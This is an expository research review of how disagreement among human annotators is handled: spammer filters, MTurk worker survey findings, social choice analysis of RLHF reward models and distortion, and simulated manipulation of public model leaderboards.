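Companies and researchers often remove annotators whose answers look unusual, assuming they were clicking without reading. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether common filters remove the right people. They needed datasets in which many people had answered the same questions and that still included the answers of known spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale, and its creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale, and 40 of the workers had been marked as spammers.

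The team compared three filters with removing people at random:

- Cohen's kappa measures how often two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. The team averaged each person's kappa with everyone else.
- CrowdTruth also rewards agreement, but it counts disagreement less on ambiguous items and gives more weight to annotators who score well themselves.
- MACE assumes that on each item an annotator either gives the correct answer or falls back on a personal spamming habit, such as always clicking "no". It estimates how often each person does which.

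Each filter ranks the annotators, and the team removed more and more people from the bottom of the list. Because most people aren't spammers, removing nobody classifies 85% of the DICES annotators and 81% of the survey workers correctly. On the survey, no filter beat that accuracy, however many people it removed. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat it only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and the best results came from removing 2% to 4%.

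The team also measured the error in the average answer to each question, meaning its distance from the average among annotators not marked as spammers. On the survey, this error changed little until the filters had removed about 5% of people, and then rose. On DICES, CrowdTruth increased it much sooner. Five percent is only about ten people on the survey and six on DICES, far fewer than the number of spammers. After removing the spammers they could detect, the filters began removing honest people with unusual opinions, which moved the average away from the honest group's. The filters also generally reduced the variety of answers, CrowdTruth most of all.

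They failed because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who did stand out tended to repeat the same answer, which made them less random than honest annotators, whose ratings vary with the texts. Suppose 60% of people answer "no" to each question. Someone who clicks "no" every time without reading agrees with 60% of the others, while an honest dissenter who answers "yes" agrees with 40%, so a filter based on agreement will remove the dissenter first.

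To check this, Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers. All three filters did well against spammers who answered at random, but kappa and CrowdTruth did worse than removing nobody when the spammers always gave the most common answer. MACE caught these spammers perfectly on DICES but failed on the survey, probably because most of the survey's questions had the same most common answer, so spammers who gave it every time looked competent.

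The 5% threshold is based on only two datasets. The original researchers also used their own judgment to label spammers, relying partly on how people had answered. If they looked for repeated answers, they would naturally have found spammers who repeat themselves, and this repetition is clearest on DICES. The finding that agreement-based filters penalise dissenters is safer, because it follows from how those filters work.

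Other researchers have since looked for evidence beyond how far an annotator is from the average. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports steady confusion between "negative" and "neutral" in labels for political texts in Setswana, which fits the indirect way people criticise politicians in that language. In later batches, confusion rose between all the labels at once, a sign that annotators were working without paying attention. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers that could both be true as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and annotators usually accepted that the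 other person had understood the comment. Having annotators review their disagreements is a better test than any of the filters, but it means paying people to do part of the work twice.

### What Mechanical Turk workers say

The survey used in the filtering study came from an earlier project on MTurk workers. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, collected 207 responses in a week from workers in the United States and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete. They took the first people to respond, so the sample probably overrepresents workers who use the site often.

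When workers were asked what would help with confusing questions, 69% wanted to know the purpose of the question and 50% wanted more context. Some apparent disagreement may therefore come from workers guessing differently about what a label is for. For example, a comment can be offensive enough to hide from children but not enough to get its author banned, and a worker who doesn't know which decision the label will inform has to guess.

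Fleisig and colleagues suggest catching careless workers with information such as the time a person spends on a task, but the survey also gives reason to doubt that time is a good measure. Of the workers surveyed, 41.5% said that when requesters set a minimum time, they spend the extra minutes on other things, and 22.4% reported having work unfairly rejected for being too fast. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work based on time unless the speed is humanly impossible. They found spam easiest to spot in required written answers, which supports Fazelpour and Fleisher's idea of asking for reasons. But that check has become weaker as language models have got better at writing plausible reasons.

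The most awkward findings for perspectivism concern demographic questions. Of the workers surveyed, 52% said that questions about age would lead them to answer untruthfully, 41.5% said the same of gender and 32% of education. Almost 80% said they would lie if they felt that a question violated their privacy. The share of answers that are false could be much lower, since these figures count workers who say they sometimes lie. But even a few false answers can distort the data on a small group. Suppose that a group makes up 10% of a pool and that 5% of members and 5% of outsiders misreport whether they belong. Then 32% of those recorded as members are really outsiders. If true members rate a comment one point higher than everyone else on average, the data will show a gap of only about two-thirds of a point.

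Errors like these affect any method that uses self-reported identity to find the target group's view, including Fleisig's 2023 system. They would tend to make groups look more alike than they are, and could contribute to the weak results for demographics in later studies. Huang and colleagues recommend asking for as little personal information as possible, explaining why it is needed, and letting people decline to answer. Following this advice should produce fewer false answers but more blanks, and the people who decline may be those with the most reason to worry about being identified.

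## Human feedback analysed as a vote

Fitting a reward model, like holding an election, combines the preferences of people who disagree. In their 2024 paper, Dai and Fleisig worked out which parts of social choice theory apply to RLHF and which need to be changed before they apply.

| | Election | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed list of candidates | Every possible prompt and answer, of which raters see only a sample |
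| Voters | A fixed set of people, who often rank every candidate | Raters who may not represent the public and who each compare a few answers |
| Goal | One winner, or a few | A score for any answer, including answers nobody has rated |
| Evaluation | Whether the voting rule obeys stated principles, or how much the result benefits voters | How well the scores, or a chatbot trained on them, do on new prompts and answers |

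Dai and Fleisig say that RLHF research has focused almost entirely on generalisation, meaning whether the scores remain accurate on new answers. That is enough if raters agree, but if they disagree, developers would still have to decide whether to follow the average rater, even if a model predicted that rater perfectly.

### Answers and raters as vectors

To put both problems in one framework, Dai and Fleisig describe each prompt and its answer as a vector a, a list of numbers that measure features of the text. Each rater i has a vector θ_i of the same length, which gives the weight that person puts on each feature. The rater's reward for the answer is the inner product ⟨θ_i, a⟩, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose an answer scores 3 for detail and 1 for tact. A rater who gives detail a weight of 2 and tact a weight of 1 assigns it a reward of 7, while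 a rater with weights of 0 and 4 assigns it 4.

The raters' vectors are random draws from a population V. V can represent a society with one shared norm and small personal differences, or one with several opposed camps. The voting rule is a function f that turns any answer's vector a into a score, even if nobody has rated that answer.

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by axioms, which are principles it should obey whatever the votes are. Dai and Fleisig adapt three axioms to compare the scores of two answers, a and a′, and include a margin ε because a very small preference may not matter.

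- Unanimity: if every rater prefers a by more than ε, the rule must too. If ⟨θ_i, a − a′⟩ > ε for all i, then f(a) − f(a′) > ε.
- Condorcet consistency: in an election, a candidate who beats each rival in a majority vote should win. In the adapted version, if the population's mean reward for a is higher by more than ε, its score must be too. If E[⟨θ, a − a′⟩] > ε, with θ drawn from V, then f(a) − f(a′) > ε.
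- Consistency: if the rule would put a ahead by more than ε for every sufficiently large subset V′ of the raters, it must do so for all of them. If f_V′(a) − f_V′(a′) > ε for every such V′, then f_V(a) − f_V(a′) > ε.

Dai and Fleisig write that the mean in the second axiom captures the idea of majority preference, but it doesn't always. Suppose, in an example that isn't from their paper, that three raters' reward differences between a and a′ are +5, −1 and −1. The mean is +1, so with any ε from 0 up to 1, the axiom requires the rule to favour a, though two of the three raters prefer a′. A true majority axiom would depend on whether ⟨θ, a − a′⟩ is positive for more than half the population. The two versions agree if preferences are spread evenly around the mean, but they can conflict when a minority feels strongly, as a target group might about a slur. The adapted axiom can then protect the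 minority, which may be desirable but isn't what Condorcet's principle requires.

The third axiom has a less serious problem. The whole population is one of its own large subsets, so the axiom's condition already includes its conclusion unless V′ must be smaller than the whole population.

### Fitting a reward model as a Borda count

The Bradley-Terry formula, which links scores to choices, assumes that everyone's preferences come from one set of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when this assumption is false, the fitted scores rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot.

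The reason is that, at the best fit, the formula predicts as many wins for each answer as it really had:

Σ_b 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Σ_b p(a, b)

Here r(a) is the score of answer a, p(a, b) is the share of people who choose a over b, and the sums run over all the other answers. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most real wins must get the highest score. Counting an answer's wins against all the others is the same as counting the answers ranked below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score.

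Suppose three voters rank three answers A, B, C and two voters rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins, although three of the five voters prefer A to B. If C is removed, A wins by three votes to two. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairs also puts B first, with a score about 0.31 above A's. It predicts that 58% of voters prefer B to A, although 60% of them prefer A.

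C affects the result because B's two supporters rank it between B and A, and the Borda count treats that gap as a sign of a stronger preference. This may be correct if those two voters really dislike A, but the gap may also be an accident of which answers the developers included.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) raise a related concern in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper that appeared in the same month as Dai and Fleisig's. In their example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. When someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, each gets 26% of first choices and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. A voting rule that avoids this satisfies an axiom called "independence of clones". The example counts first choices, but they say the Borda count also "badly violates" this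 axiom. This matters for chatbots because they often produce several nearly identical answers to one prompt.

Dai and Fleisig treat axioms as one approach among several, while Conitzer and colleagues emphasise them more and also propose adding an explicit voting step to RLHF. A jury would rank each set of answers, and developers would combine the rankings using a rule they had chosen openly. Alternatively, a model could predict how each kind of person would rate an answer, much as Fleisig's 2023 system does, and developers could combine the predictions for a representative sample of people.

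No voting rule can satisfy every axiom. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule always gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ignores third options when ranking two, one person's ranking must always prevail. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from such results that public input is hopeless, because the axioms that matter depend on the decision. They cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that the Borda count often works well but that key moral decisions may call for majority rule.

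Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) found a more basic failure in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Like Dai and Fleisig, they represent answers and raters as vectors and rewards as inner products. They proved that a Bradley-Terry fit can then rank answer *b* above answer *a* even when every rater prefers *a*. It can also fail to return the ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when the model can express that ranking.

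The Borda count itself never overrides a unanimous preference. The two results are compatible because Siththaranjan and colleagues let every answer have any score, whereas Ge and colleagues require scores to follow from a fixed list of features. Changing one answer's score then changes the scores of others that share its features, so the fitted model may rank a unanimous pair wrongly if that reduces errors elsewhere. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that passes both tests, based on how many other answers each answer beats by majority. Real reward models adjust their features during training, so the proof shows that the usual method can fail but not how often it does.

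### What ballots leave out

Distortion, the other approach Dai and Fleisig recommend, measures how much worse off people can be because ballots don't record how strongly voters feel. Suppose three people value answer a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, while two others value a at 0 and b at 1. A majority vote chooses a, whose average value is 0.36, but b's average is 0.70, about 1.9 times as high. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest such ratio between the best choice and the winner for any set of values that fits the ballots.

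Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their choices train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the well-off users slightly but seriously harms the students who need it. The researchers also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average value of each answer. But the usual method ranks answers by average value if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. Giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

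Dai and Fleisig saw that distortion couldn't simply be copied from elections, since raters choose with some randomness and see few of the options. They suggested giving each feature j a hidden weight w_j, so that a rater's choices follow

r_θ,w(a) = Σ_j θ_j w_j a_j

while the rater's real benefit depends only on θ. Suppose a rater cares equally about length and accuracy, but length counts three times as much when they are labelling in a hurry. A long answer with 3 for length and 1 for accuracy is really worth 4 to them, and a better one with 1 and 4 is worth 5. While labelling, they score the two answers 10 and 7 and choose the long one. The weights could also represent how much it matters to get a feature right. Someone may like both long answers and answers without gender stereotypes, but mind much more if the model gets the stereotypes wrong.

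The developers would then look for scores that do well under the worst weights consistent with the choices, instead of scores that make those choices most probable. However, they can infer only the product of θ_j and w_j from the choices. Doubling one and halving the other would not change the data, so the method needs an assumption about how they are related, as Dai and Fleisig recognise.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, carried out the first systematic analysis, crediting Dai and Fleisig with an earlier call for one. They gave each person values between 0 and 1 and assumed that the person chooses a over b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b)))), where u is the person's value for an answer and β measures how closely choices follow values. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

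(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

When β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99% of the time, yet the limit is still about 2.5. This means that in the worst case people get about 40% of the achievable average value, however many take part.

For large β, the distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least about twice this minimum. It can grow exponentially with β when developers limit how far the chatbot may move from its starting point, as they usually do. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative whose goal is a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average, reaches the minimum with or without this limit.

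A later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, was more favourable to RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. Without a mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. This result supports collecting new comparisons of the current model's own answers instead of reusing old data, but it doesn't remove the minimum loss that Gölz and colleagues found.

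Both analyses average over everyone, so a small group can do badly without changing the result much. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that limits distortion within each of many overlapping groups by giving users different answers depending on their groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, where 1 means the group does as well as it would with the best fixed mix for that group. The method requires knowing who belongs to which group, which is difficult when people lie about their demographics. It also can't be used for decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as whether to remove a comment.

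### A test on leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank language models by asking users to choose between answers from two anonymous models. Many leaderboards fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, so they should share the weaknesses of the Borda count. Fleisig tested this with Joachim Baumann, Dirk Hovy and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a co-author of the Borda proof. Their paper, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), used over 100,000 public votes on 55 models from the LMArena leaderboard.

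They simulated three kinds of manipulation. Insincere votes raised some models by up to 20 places, or 15 with a simpler method. Adding copies of other models raised some by up to 15 places, as did choosing prompts in a language in which a model ranks well. Doing both raised some by up to 45 places, although only nine models rose by more than ten.

If each model's results depended only on a single overall strength, adding a copy of a third model wouldn't change the order of the others, apart from random error. But a model may do unusually well against particular rivals, and the more of those rivals there are, the higher its average. This is how C helped B in the example with five voters. Fleisig and colleagues also found signs of the effect without any manipulation. Including or excluding one family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, moved others by up to four places. Removing the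 same number of votes at random accounted for some of this movement but not all.

These results support the theory even though the proof assumes that models are paired evenly, which LMArena doesn't do. The number of places a model moves can exaggerate the effect, because a small change in score moves it past several others when many models have similar scores. The researchers worked on a copy of the data and didn't try to change the live rankings. They found that the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, and LMArena's main text leaderboard has over five million votes.

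One defence they propose is based on the "harmonic" version of the Borda count used in elections on the Pacific island of Nauru. A first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2 and a third place 1/3, so the order of options low on a ballot matters less. In the five-voter example, A would get 3.67 points and B 3.5, and A would win with or without C. Leaderboard users don't rank every model, so Fleisig and colleagues ranked the models by their head-to-head results and gave more weight to wins by those near the top. This reduced the largest rise caused by adding copies from 15 places to 8. But the largest rise for each model, averaged across models, went up slightly from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change prevents extreme cases without making the ranking more stable overall.

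They also suggest limiting the number of similar models, verifying voters and looking for people whose votes always help the same model. To counter selected prompts, a leaderboard could group prompts by language or subject and give each group equal weight. That would be harder to manipulate, but counting a rarely used language as much as English is also a decision about whose preferences matter.

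In 2024, Dai and Fleisig called resistance to strategic voting "a less pressing concern" for reward models, arguing that there are very many possible answers and that the result is a set of scores, not a single winner. They also cited research on a simpler kind of model in which around 10% of raters had to coordinate to change the output substantially. The leaderboard study is consistent with this, since its largest shifts from voting came from extra votes equal to about 10% of the data. A leaderboard has a short list of options and a public ranking worth money to the companies on it, and anyone can vote. By contrast, a paid rater comparing two answers usually can't tell how the choice will affect the chatbot and has little to gain from lying. Dai and Fleisig thought poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases were probably more common problems.

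Their argument is weaker if feedback comes from users who care about the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to the score they want. If the median were used instead, the result would be 6 either way. Researchers have since begun to design training methods that account for this kind of misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one, the Median-of-MLEs, which is meant to leave raters with little to gain from false comparisons.

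### Human feedback in current training

The vote also changes when people write principles and an AI model does the judging. RLHF is still widely used, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a technique that all the leading laboratories use. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the goal of the later stages of training as behaviour that fits the values in Claude's "constitution", a written statement of principles. The two are versions of a model that Anthropic released that September. The card also says that Anthropic still uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it does not give their share of the feedback.

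As Conitzer and colleagues describe the original version of this approach, an AI judge reads some of the principles and two answers, and its probability of choosing each answer becomes training data for a reward model. The disagreement may then be among the people who write the principles. Anthropic's researchers said they wrote their first set "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research.

The Borda result can still apply, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count conflicting objectives, as well as conflicting people, among the things a reward model can't detect. They tested this on Anthropic data in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and used the low end of that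 range, which penalised answers that scored very differently on the two objectives. The failure rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Conitzer and colleagues suggest going further and treating each principle as a voter with its own ratings, so that developers have to choose how to combine those ratings.
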